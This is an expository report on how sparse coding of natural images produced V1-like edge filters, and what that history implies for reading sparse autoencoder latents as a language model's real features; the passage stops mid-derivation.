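# What visual neuroscience learned about whether sparse codes reveal a system's real features

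## Sparse codes, visual neurons and the question of what a match proves

Sparse coding describes each input, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large set learned from the data. This set is called the dictionary, and each element is a direction in the space of possible inputs. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field ran a sparse coding algorithm on photographs of natural scenes. The elements it learned closely resembled the patterns of light and dark that neurons respond to in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many researchers took the resemblance as evidence that V1 itself uses a sparse code.

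Researchers who study artificial neural networks now run nearly the same computation on the internal signals of language models, using a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They hope to find the variables the model computes with. The method descends directly from the work of Olshausen and Field, whom researchers at Conjecture, an AI company, cited when they tried it on a small language model.

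A sparse coding algorithm returns a dictionary for almost any data, and the dictionary often looks meaningful. The method therefore comes with an old problem, which is how to tell how much of the dictionary comes from the brain or network under study and how much comes from everything else that went into the computation.

### Receptive fields and Gabor functions

A visual neuron responds to only a small part of the scene. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field where a stimulus can influence its firing. They recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and bars of light on a screen in front of them, and classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". A simple cell's field divides into excitatory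 regions, where light raises the firing rate, and inhibitory regions, where light lowers it. Lighting more of one region strengthens the effect, while lighting both kinds at once produces little or no response. A map of the regions therefore predicts, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to other shapes.

Cells in the retina also have such regions, arranged as a disc and a surrounding ring. In simple cells the regions lie side by side with straight, parallel borders, which gives each cell a preferred orientation. Turning a bar of light more than 5 or 10 degrees from that orientation usually weakened the response greatly. The count of 233 is slightly uncertain, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of those cells mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some might have behaved in more complex ways on further study.

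Modellers now use "receptive field" to mean the pattern of light and dark a cell responds to, represented as a small picture with one weight per pixel. To estimate it, they show the cell thousands of images of random noise and average them, weighting each image by the cell's response to it. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* uses this method on simulated cells, with 70,000 noise images of 16 by 16 pixels. The method assumes that the cell adds up its inputs linearly. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, describes the reconstruction as an inverse problem that may require an explicit model of the neuron, so the biological side of the comparison also depends on assumptions.

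The standard description of a simple cell's receptive field is the Gabor function, a sine wave under a bell-shaped envelope:

$$G(x,y) = A\,\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

$$x' = (x-x_0)\cos\theta + (y-y_0)\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -(x-x_0)\sin\theta + (y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

The point $(x_0, y_0)$ is the centre of the field. The angle $\theta$ rotates the axes so that $x'$ runs across the stripes and $y'$ along them. The amplitude $A$ sets the strength of the pattern, and the spatial frequency $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. The phase $\phi$ shifts the wave under the envelope, so a phase of 0 puts a bright bar in the middle and a phase of 90 degrees puts an edge there. The widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far the envelope reaches across and along the stripes.

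An image model's filters, the patterns of weights it applies to its input, are the counterpart of receptive fields. To compare the two, researchers fit Gabor functions to both and check whether the fitted numbers fall in the same range. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* does this with learned filters and macaque V1 cells, using the products $\sigma_x f$ and $\sigma_y f$, which express the size of the envelope in wavelengths. The paper describes its fitting procedure as not very reliable and discards the filters that it fits badly. *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input* uses the same measure for a model trained to predict what comes next. A match on this measure shows only that a few numbers per filter agree. Lindeberg notes that the Gabor function is the most common model of receptive fields, but prefers derivatives of a Gaussian, which follow from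 symmetry requirements.

### The objective and its penalties

Nearly every method in this story minimises some version of one quantity. In the form that Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, use for both classical sparse coding and SAEs, leaving aside a restriction on signs, it is

$$\min_{D,\,z}\ \sum_{x}\ \lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

Here $x$ is one input, the columns of the matrix $D$ are the dictionary elements, and $z$ lists the weights that describe this input. The first term is the squared error between the input and its reconstruction $Dz$. The second is the penalty, which keeps few elements active, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Capping the length of the columns stops the algorithm from lowering the penalty just by shrinking all the weights and lengthening the elements to match.

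The penalty matters most when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than the input has dimensions. For example, if three elements point in different directions in a plane, any point can be written as a combination of any two of them, or of all three in infinitely many ways. All these combinations reconstruct the point exactly, so the penalty determines which one is chosen.

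The most literal penalty would be the number of active elements. Its average per input, known as L0, is the usual measure of how sparse a code is, but the number changes in jumps, so a training algorithm has no slope to follow. The classical substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute weights. For a single element of length one whose unpenalised weight would be $a > 0$, the algorithm minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ over $z \ge 0$. The solution is $z = a - \lambda/2$ when $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$ and zero otherwise, so L1 sets weak weights to zero and also shrinks strong ones.

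In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid the shrinkage with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest weights on each input, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty term. JumpReLU, one of the designs Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, learns a separate threshold for each unit. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Training penalises the L0 count directly, using an approximate slope where the true one does not exist.

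These choices change the answer. Suppose three perpendicular elements have unpenalised weights of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4. L1 with $\lambda = 1$ returns 2.5, 0.7 and 0. TopK with $k = 2$ returns 3.0, 1.2 and 0, and a threshold of 1.5 leaves only the 3.0.

A unit in a sparse code is silent for most inputs and responds strongly to a few, so the distribution of its values has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Kurtosis measures how peaked and long-tailed a distribution is. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for a typical sparse unit.

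### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

When a neural network processes an input, each neuron in a layer takes on a number, called its activation. A neuron doesn't always stand for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

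A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

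Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A nonlinear readout that treats a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second fails only when both are on and cancel, which is rare when $p$ is small. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99 percent at $p = 0.01$. A purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

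Mixed responses in neurons do not prove superposition, though. If a network with two neurons stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the two directions do not overlap.

An SAE attempts to undo superposition. It takes the activation vector $h$ of one layer and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = D z + b_d$$

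The encoder multiplies $h$ by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each unit and applies the function $\sigma$, which is TopK, JumpReLU or plain ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). The result $z$ has many more entries than $h$, nearly all of them zero. Each entry, together with its column of $D$, is a latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent's column by the latent's value and adds the results to get $\hat h$. Training adjusts all the weights until $\hat h$ is close to $h$ and $z$ is acceptably sparse. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

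Classical sparse coding runs a new search for the best weights for each input, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE, though it is the weaker method, partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

This report uses "latent" for what the method returns and "feature" for a variable that the network itself represents and uses. Whether a given latent corresponds to a feature is an open question in each case. The field uses "feature" more loosely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They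 were agnostic, but took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

Good scores do not prove that an SAE has found a system's real features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could rebuild every activation perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, yet reveal no structure. Another common measure, the auto-interpretability score, records how well a language model predicts where a latent fires when given a written description of that latent. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well, although it covers many places where the latent does not fire.

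### Coding the inputs or coding the activations

Olshausen and Field trained their algorithm only on photographs and compared the resulting filters with V1 afterwards. The resemblance is appealing because nobody had tuned the filters to neural data. For the same reason, the filters carry no information about any particular brain. They can bear on the cortex only through the argument that V1 probably follows the same principle, since that principle produces filters like those found in V1.

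An SAE is trained on the activations of the system it is meant to explain, so its latents describe that system's activity, at least in the sense that they reconstruct it. But researchers usually have no independent measurement of the network's features, of the kind that electrode recordings provided in vision, so they judge the latents by reconstruction, sparsity and how sensible they look. Researchers also claim more. As Shi and colleagues observe, a dictionary fitted to activations is treated as an estimate of an unknown representation inside the model, not just as a compact description of data. This requires the latents to be the right directions, but it doesn't require the language model to perform sparse coding.

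### Where structure comes from, and when a match counts

| Source of structure | Sparse coding of photographs | SAE on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Edges and textures in the scenes | Word frequencies, grammar and topics in the text |
| Preprocessing | Often whitening, which removes pairwise correlations and gives every direction equal variance | Often centring the activations and scaling them to equal length |
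| Architecture | Patch size; a linear sum of elements | The language model's wiring; the SAE's one-pass encoder |
| Penalty | The form of $R$ and the value of $\lambda$ | L1, TopK or learned thresholds, and the resulting L0 |
| Dictionary size and random start | Number of elements and their initial values | Number of latents and their initial weights |
| What the system has learned | Nothing, since no brain enters the computation | The language model's trained weights |

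Interpretability researchers are looking for only the bottom row, but the other rows can produce results that look like it. A network with random weights still preserves much of the structure of its input text, so some experimenters train SAEs on untrained networks for comparison. Hindupur and colleagues show that using a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder also assumes that a flat boundary can separate concepts, while using TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle. Conjecture's researchers planted known features in artificial data and found that an SAE recovered them only when the L1 strength and the dictionary size suited each other. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data well but got the features wrong, an error that researchers can't check for in the same way on a real network because they have no list of its true features.

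What, then, should count as evidence? A match supports a hypothesis only as far as the match would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. Probability theory puts this as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid H)}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not } H)}$$

How strongly the match supports a sparse code depends on how often it would also occur without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cortex with a sparse code would produce the match 95 times in 100. If a cortex without one would produce it 90 times in 100, a person who began at even odds should become about 51 percent confident that the code is sparse. If a cortex without one would produce it only 5 times in 100, an equally good match should raise that confidence to 95 percent.

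How strongly a match supports a hypothesis depends mainly on how probable the match would be if the hypothesis were false. One can often estimate that probability with a null model, a comparison system or method that lacks the structure of interest. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a network that had learned chess from lists of moves, then tested how well the latents reveal the position of the pieces. At an early layer the score was 0.52 out of 1, although direct tests found little information about the board there. The score had counted pieces still on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. With those squares masked, it fell to 0.01.

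The hypothesis needs to be stated just as carefully. Shi and colleagues separate six claims about a feature, ranging from the claim that the activations contain information about it to an account of the network's computation that predicts the results of new interventions. One of the claims between these is that the method has found the feature's true direction. This raises the question of identifiability, which is whether the data and the model's assumptions allow only one answer, apart from the order and scale of the dictionary elements. A decoder may read a feature's value accurately even when the dictionary is undetermined, so evidence that the information is present can give no support to the claim that the direction is right. For the 1996 filters, the hypothesis was that V1 uses a sparse code, and the alternatives include every other process that turns natural images into small oriented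 patterns.

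## How sparse coding of photographs produces edge filters

The receptive fields of simple cells are localized and oriented, and they are also bandpass, which means that each responds to detail in a limited range of sizes. Before 1996, several groups had trained learning algorithms on photographs to try to get filters with all three properties. Olshausen and Field noted in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that none had produced a full set of such filters, meaning a set that could describe any image patch.

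### Why principal components miss edges

Several of those attempts used learning rules that amount to principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to it, and so on. When Olshausen and Field ran it on patches of 8 by 8 pixels, they got 64 components that spread over the whole patch, and most of them resembled no known receptive field. The first few looked oriented, but only because they consisted of a few low-frequency waves, which carry most of the variance in natural scenes. Edges did not produce this orientation, because the components looked the same for images that had the same strength at each spatial frequency but randomized phases, which look like clouds of noise.

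PCA fails here because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Those correlations determine the strength of each spatial frequency but not its phase, which is how the waves line up. A step edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose phases all agree at the edge, so an algorithm that ignores phase can't tell an edge from noise with the same frequency strengths.

Lines and edges require statistics on at least three points at once. Olshausen and Field (1996) demonstrated this in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* with a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of every pair of pixels within an 8-pixel radius, then flipped pixels in a new image until its statistics were close to those of the original. The new image had no lines. When they instead matched the joint distribution of whole 3 by 3 blocks, the short oriented strokes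 came back, even though each block reached only one pixel from its centre.

### From photographs to patches

The main experiment used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Before any learning, Olshausen and Field multiplied the strength of each spatial frequency $f$ by

$$R(f) = f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4}, \qquad f_0 = 200 \text{ cycles per picture}$$

The factor $f$ whitens the images. Amplitude in natural scenes falls roughly as $1/f$, so multiplying by $f$ makes it roughly equal across frequencies. Without this step, the squared error would depend mostly on the low frequencies. The exponential factor suppresses the finest detail, where the square grid of pixels creates artefacts. It keeps 94 percent of the amplitude at 100 cycles per picture, 37 percent at 200 and about 7 percent at 256, the finest pattern a row of 512 pixels can carry.

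They then cut out 16-by-16-pixel patches and trained a dictionary of 192 elements on them. 192 is fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, but the filter had left the patches with fewer than 256 meaningful dimensions.

### The penalty and the two loops

The objective has the form given earlier, with the penalty $\sum_i S(z_i/\sigma)$ on the weights $z_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale. Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$ as $S(x)$. All three gave qualitatively similar results, and they used the logarithm for the published dictionary.

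Each version of the penalty is larger when activity is spread over many elements than when the same activity is concentrated in a few. Under the logarithmic version, two weights of 1 have a penalty of $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, while a weight of $\sqrt 2$ and a weight of zero, which have the same sum of squares, have a penalty of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The logarithmic penalty has zero slope at zero, so unlike L1 it pushes small weights toward zero without usually making them exactly zero. A count of nonzero weights would therefore be a poor measure of how sparse the 1996 code is.

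Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop holds the dictionary fixed and finds the weights for one patch. Writing $d_i$ for the $i$-th dictionary element, and leaving out constant factors, each weight changes at the rate

$$\dot z_i = d_i\cdot x \;-\; \sum_j (d_i\cdot d_j)\,z_j \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{z_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

until it settles. The first term measures how well the element matches the patch. The second subtracts whatever the active elements already account for, so elements that overlap compete with one another. The third is the slope of the penalty and pulls the weight toward zero. In practice Olshausen and Field used a faster numerical method, conjugate gradients, to reach the minimum, and stopped when the objective changed by less than 1 percent.

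The outer loop then adjusts the dictionary:

$$\Delta d_i = \eta\,\big\langle z_i\,(x - Dz)\big\rangle$$

Here $x - Dz$ is the part of the patch that the code did not reconstruct, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the angle brackets average over patches. The update moves each element toward this remainder in proportion to the element's activity. The algorithm also rescales the elements so that all the weights keep equal variance, which serves the same purpose as capping the elements' length. Olshausen and Field started the dictionary at random values and updated it after every 100 patches. It stabilized after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

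### What the algorithm learned

Nearly all the elements were small oriented patterns of light and dark at different positions and scales. The exceptions were low-frequency elements that covered more of the patch. The elements had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with roughly 1.5 for simple cells, and an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with roughly 2 for the cells. Olshausen and Field called the two sets of values "reasonably similar".

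A unit's receptive field may differ from its dictionary element, because competition between units and the sparsity penalty also shape its response. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped the receptive fields as a physiologist might, by presenting a single spot at every position and recording the responses. The fields looked much like the dictionary elements but were somewhat smaller.

Olshausen and Field also compared the trained dictionary with the initial random one, keeping the penalty at the same strength. Training raised the kurtosis of the weights from 7.0 to 20 and lowered their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are, from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. The starting kurtosis of 7.0 shows that even the random dictionary produced a fairly sparse code, which they attributed to the penalty. Sparse activity by itself is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured any structure in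 the photographs.

### Artificial images with known components

Photographs have no known correct dictionary to check the algorithm's results against, so Olshausen and Field ran it on three sets of artificial images whose components they had chosen. The first set was made of single pixels, each switched on independently with a strength drawn from a sharply peaked distribution. The second used gratings, which are stripes that fill the whole patch, and the third used overlapping Gabor functions. In all three cases the algorithm started from a random dictionary and recovered the components.

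The first two sets are also evidence that the small oriented patches don't come from the algorithm alone. It didn't produce them from pixels, which have no orientation, or from gratings, which have no location, so the localized and oriented elements must depend heavily on the filtered photographs. Olshausen and Field remarked that the result should surprise nobody, since natural images contain localized, oriented structures.

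All three sets contained sparse components added together linearly, as the algorithm assumes. Its success on them shows that the search works when those assumptions hold. Photographs are harder because objects in them block one another from view instead of adding together.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA), a second route to similar filters, began with the problem of separating mixed sounds. When two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a different mixture of their voices. ICA tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. It models the recordings as $x = As$, where $s$ holds the unknown sources and $A$ the unknown mixing weights, and looks for a matrix $W$ that makes the outputs $u = Wx$ statistically independent, so that knowing one output gives no information about the others.

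Removing correlations only partly determines the filters. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain that any rotation of white data is also white, so whitening can't identify the correct rotation. For patches of 144 pixels, this leaves 10,296 of the 20,736 parameters undetermined. ICA finds the rotation by using the fact that a sum of independent variables is usually more Gaussian than the variables themselves. The directions in which the data are least Gaussian are therefore good candidates for the original sources. If the sources are all Gaussian, the white data have the same distribution in every direction, and ICA can't find the rotation.

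Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, applied ICA to 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Their version passes each output through an S-shaped function $g$, with values from 0 to 1, and adjusts $W$ to maximize the joint entropy of the results. Outputs that repeat one another lower this entropy, so maximizing it tends to make them independent. The 144 resulting filters were localized and mostly oriented. Random starting weights and unwhitened data gave similar results, but more slowly.

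This looks like independent confirmation, since the objective mentions neither sparsity nor reconstruction. Written out, though, it is much closer to the 1996 objective than it seems. Up to a constant, Bell and Sejnowski maximize

$$\log|\det W| + \sum_i \big\langle \log g'(u_i)\big\rangle$$

For the logistic function they used, $-\log g'(u)$ equals $2\log\big(2\cosh(u/2)\big)$, which is close to $|u|$ when $|u|$ is large, so the second term is a smoothed L1 penalty. The first term keeps the filters from shrinking all the outputs to zero. Reconstruction error drops out because $W$ is square and invertible, so the outputs always determine the patch exactly. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, had already shown that the two algorithms are formally related by treating sparse coding as a search for the most probable dictionary. Bell and Sejnowski described choosing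 this $g$ as assuming that the sources have long-tailed distributions.

Unlike this version of ICA, sparse coding allows an overcomplete dictionary and can ignore directions with little variance. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on their own photographs, the filters were localized, but the dictionary elements, the columns of $A$, were edges that ran across the patch. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's filtered images, the elements became localized Gabor-like patches at several scales. They attributed part of the original difference from sparse coding's results to preprocessing. Localization, one of the properties compared with V1, thus depended partly on a filter that the experimenters had applied before learning.

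ICA assumes that the data are mixtures of independent sources, but it also produces filters when that assumption is false. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that the filters are then the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. Edge filters from ICA therefore don't show that photographs are mixtures of independent edges.

### Three claims about V1

These experiments bear on three claims that are easy to run together:

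- Natural images have sparse structure.
- The receptive fields in V1 suit that structure.
- V1 learns, or computes, by minimizing a sparse objective.

Good evidence supports the claim that some directions in natural images are much sparser than others. Any weighted sum of Gaussian pixels is Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0. On photographs, Bell and Sejnowski measured an average excess kurtosis of 3.74 for PCA filters and 4.5 for a set of whitening filters, neither of which is designed to produce sparse outputs. Differences in contrast could explain some of this, because a mixture of nearly blank and high-contrast patches gives long tails in every direction. But contrast differences alone would affect all directions of whitened data equally, and the ICA filters reached 10.04. The claim holds only for natural images. Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, stresses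 that no code is sparse for every possible input.

The learned filters resemble receptive fields, which is some evidence that receptive fields fit the structure of natural images. Graham describes more direct evidence from a 1994 simulation by Field, in which V1-like filters applied to natural scenes gave sparse responses without any learning. It is less clear how much benefit this fit brings. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, found that the extra gain from ICA was always less than 2 percent, so filters can match the structure of images well and still bring surprisingly little improvement on the objective that produces the edge filters.

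Neither algorithm provides direct evidence that V1 minimizes anything, and the claim that it does could mean two different things. V1 might have acquired its filters through something like the outer loop, over a lifetime or over evolution, and then apply them unchanged. Or it might run something like the inner loop at every glance, with neurons competing to represent the scene. Olshausen and Field noted that a network could carry out both loops with local signals, so a brain could feasibly do this, but that doesn't show that any brain does. Bell and Sejnowski conceded that their rule needs information from across the network. They concluded only that simple cells can be interpreted as reducing redundancy, whether or not any biological system implements such a rule.

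In *Nature*, Olshausen and Field wrote that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are together "sufficient to account for the principal spatial properties" of simple-cell receptive fields. These conditions could be sufficient without being the ones that actually shape the receptive fields. The researchers left direction selectivity and the strongly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages as open challenges. The workshop paper has a bolder claim, that sparse coding is a "compelling functional explanation".

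Olshausen and Field (1997) followed with a longer account, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set: A strategy employed by V1?*, whose subtitle poses the link to V1 as a question. The paper also moved toward something that recordings could test. In an overcomplete code, only the elements needed for a given image become active, so a unit's response is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose three elements of length one point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane, and the L1 penalty is weak enough to ignore its shrinkage. An input of length one along 0 degrees activates only the first element, and one along 90 degrees activates only the last. When the two inputs are added, the code with the smallest L1 penalty uses only the middle element, with a weight of 1.41. A linear unit that didn't respond to either input alone wouldn't respond to their sum.

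Olshausen and Field suggested that such departures from linearity might explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had observed in simple cells, and could yield predictions about how neurons interact when an animal views natural scenes. These predictions concern the inner loop, and would not hold for a cortex that merely applied fixed edge filters. The shapes of the filters do much less to distinguish sparse coding from other accounts. In 1996, Olshausen and Field had already listed eight other studies of learning algorithms based on similar principles, and judged that all of them seemed able to produce similar results.

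## What the images contribute: many learning rules give the same filters

In *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, Brito and Gerstner (2016) explained why so many algorithms produce edge filters. For a single neuron, sparse coding, ICA and several models of how synapses change reduce to one learning rule with one adjustable function. On whitened photographs, roughly half of all choices of that function produce the same kind of filter.

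The rule is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection between two neurons changes according to the activity on both sides of it. A neuron with weights $w$ receives the input $x$ and responds with $y = g(w\cdot x)$, where $g$ describes how the firing rate depends on the total input. Each weight then changes in proportion to its own input multiplied by some function $h$ of the response:

$$\Delta w \;\propto\; x\,h\big(g(w\cdot x)\big) \;=\; x\,f(w\cdot x)$$

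Only the combined function $f$ affects the learning. A neuron with a curved $g$ and a straight $h$ can therefore learn the same filter as one with a straight $g$ and a curved $h$, although the two are biologically different.

### Sparse coding with a single unit

To put sparse coding in this form, take a dictionary with a single element $w$ of length one and a weight $y$ that can't be negative. The objective for one patch is

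$$E = \tfrac12\lVert x - y\,w\rVert^2 + \lambda S(y)$$

The inner loop finds the best $y$ for the patch. Setting the slope of $E$ with respect to $y$ to zero, and using $w\cdot w = 1$, gives

$$y + \lambda S'(y) = w\cdot x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = g(w\cdot x)$$

where $g$ is the inverse of the function $y + \lambda S'(y)$. The penalty affects learning only through the shape of $g$. Under L1, $g(u)$ is $u-\lambda$ above $\lambda$ and zero below it. Under $\log(1+y^2)$, the penalty behind the published 1996 dictionary, $g$ has no threshold but squeezes small values. With $\lambda = 3$, an input of 1 gives a response of about 0.15, while an input of 8 gives about 7.2.

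The outer loop moves $w$ down the slope of the squared error:

$$\Delta w \;\propto\; y\,(x - y\,w) \;=\; x\,y - y^2 w$$

The second term points along $w$, so it can change only the length of $w$, and the constraint holds that at one. What remains is

$$\Delta w \;\propto\; x\,g(w\cdot x)$$

which is the Hebbian rule with $f = g$. In a larger dictionary, as Brito and Gerstner show, each unit applies the same rule to the part of the patch that the other units have not reconstructed. ICA fits the scheme the other way round. Its units respond linearly and the curve is in $h$, with $f(u) = -\tanh u$ for a common version.

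Brito and Gerstner also worked out $f$ for a realistic cortical neuron, using one published model of how such cells fire and another of how synapses in the visual cortex change. With this $f$, an input current below 0.08 nanoamperes leaves synapses unchanged, a current between 0.08 and 0.23 nanoamperes weakens the active ones, and a stronger current strengthens them.

### Ten functions and their opposites

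If the length of $w$ is fixed, the rule moves $w$ toward a direction that maximizes the average of $F(w\cdot x)$, where $F$ is the integral of $f$. This is a form of what statisticians call projection pursuit, a search through one-dimensional projections of a dataset for one with an unusual distribution.

Brito and Gerstner cut a million patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs and whitened them. They then trained a single neuron from random starting weights with each of ten functions, and again with the sign of each function reversed.

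| Function $f(u)$ | Where it comes from | Filter learned | Filter with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic above a threshold | Models of cortical synapses | Localized, oriented | Random pattern |
| $u-\theta$ above a threshold, otherwise 0 | Sparse coding with L1 | Localized, oriented | Random pattern |
| $u$ above a threshold, otherwise 0 | Sparse coding with L0 | Localized, oriented | Random pattern |
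| Inverse of $y + 2\lambda y/(1+y^2)$ | Sparse coding with the logarithmic penalty | Localized, oriented | Random pattern |
| $-\tanh u$ | ICA | Localized, oriented | Random pattern |
| $u^3$ | ICA based on kurtosis | Localized, oriented | Random pattern |
| $-\sin u$ | Added as a test | Localized, oriented | Random pattern |
| $u$ | PCA | None preferred | None preferred |
| $\lvert u\rvert - 2$ where positive, otherwise 0 | Added as a test | Localized, not oriented | Localized, not oriented |
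| $-\cos u$ | Added as a test | Localized, not oriented | Localized, not oriented |

The row for $-\sin u$ is perhaps the most informative, because this function has no obvious rationale as a theory of the cortex, yet it gives the same kind of filter as the functions that have one.

The linear rule fails because its $F$ is $u^2/2$, so it maximizes variance, and whitening has already made the variance equal in every direction. The last two functions are symmetric about zero, so their $F$ takes opposite values for $u$ and $-u$. If photographs were exactly as likely as their negatives, the average of $F$ would be zero for every filter. The two are not quite equally likely, and this small asymmetry is enough to produce localized spots without an orientation.

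To predict which functions work, Brito and Gerstner defined a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\langle F(\ell)\rangle - \langle F(n)\rangle}{\sigma_F}$$

Here $\ell$ is a Laplacian random variable, $n$ is a Gaussian variable with the same variance, and $\sigma_F$ is a positive scale factor. The Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, represents the output of a localized edge filter on photographs, and the Gaussian represents a less peaked alternative. For $f = u^3$, the average of $F = u^4/4$ is 1.5 for the Laplacian and 0.75 for the Gaussian, so the index is positive and the rule should learn edges. For $f = u$, both averages are 0.5 and the index is zero. Reversing the sign of $f$ reverses the sign of the index, which is why about half of all functions work.

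A function from the right family can still fail if its parameters are wrong. If the quadratic rule starts weakening synapses at an input of 1 standard deviation, it must switch to strengthening them before the input reaches about 3.5 standard deviations. Otherwise the index turns negative and the neuron learns a random pattern. The logarithmic penalty gives a positive but weak index at every strength above zero.

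### One neuron is enough

Each filter in the table came from a neuron that learned alone. A single neuron can't form an overcomplete dictionary or show sparse activity across a population. Olshausen and Field argued in 1997 that localized, oriented filters require an overcomplete code. Brito and Gerstner reject this, and they separate two meanings of "sparse" that the literature often merges. It can mean that few neurons in a population are active at once, or that a single neuron's responses have a long-tailed distribution, which is the only kind of sparseness edge filters need.

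Competition between neurons makes the filters more varied. In 50 separate runs with one neuron, most filters came out horizontal or vertical, at random positions. When 50 neurons inhibited one another, their filters covered more positions and orientations, and with 1,000 neurons the filters covered the full range. However, the single-neuron result depends on thorough whitening. The 1996 whitening filter leaves some extra variance at low frequencies. On images prepared with it, small networks learned patterns that spread over the patch, and localized filters appeared only with 1,000 competing neurons.

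In the probabilistic version of sparse coding, the penalty expresses an assumption about how often each weight takes each value. Very different assumptions give nearly the same filters, so sensible filters are weaker evidence for the assumption than they are commonly taken to be. Brito and Gerstner also note that the learned responses generally don't follow the assumed distribution.

Changing the data has a much larger effect. Brito and Gerstner applied the same quadratic rule to recordings of speech, represented as energy over time and frequency, and obtained fields localized in both. They also simulated misaligned eyes by giving the neuron unrelated patches from the left and right eye. The neuron had learned to respond to both eyes when the patches matched, but now it learned to respond to only one, as neurons do in animals raised with misaligned eyes. Brito and Gerstner also cite Saxe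 and colleagues (2011), who found that different algorithms learn similar fields from sounds and touch, and Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), who found the same for abnormal visual experience.

In the ratio introduced earlier, this raises the probability of a match without a sparse code. A cortex would develop oriented filters from whitened natural images if its synapses followed almost any rule with a positive index. Brito and Gerstner conclude that researchers can't use oriented filters to distinguish between theories of what the cortex optimizes, and can't easily use the variety of filter shapes either.

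### Why the rules agree

An example with two dimensions shows what the rules have in common. Take two sources with a variance of 1, and look at the mixture

$$u = s_1\cos t + s_2\sin t$$

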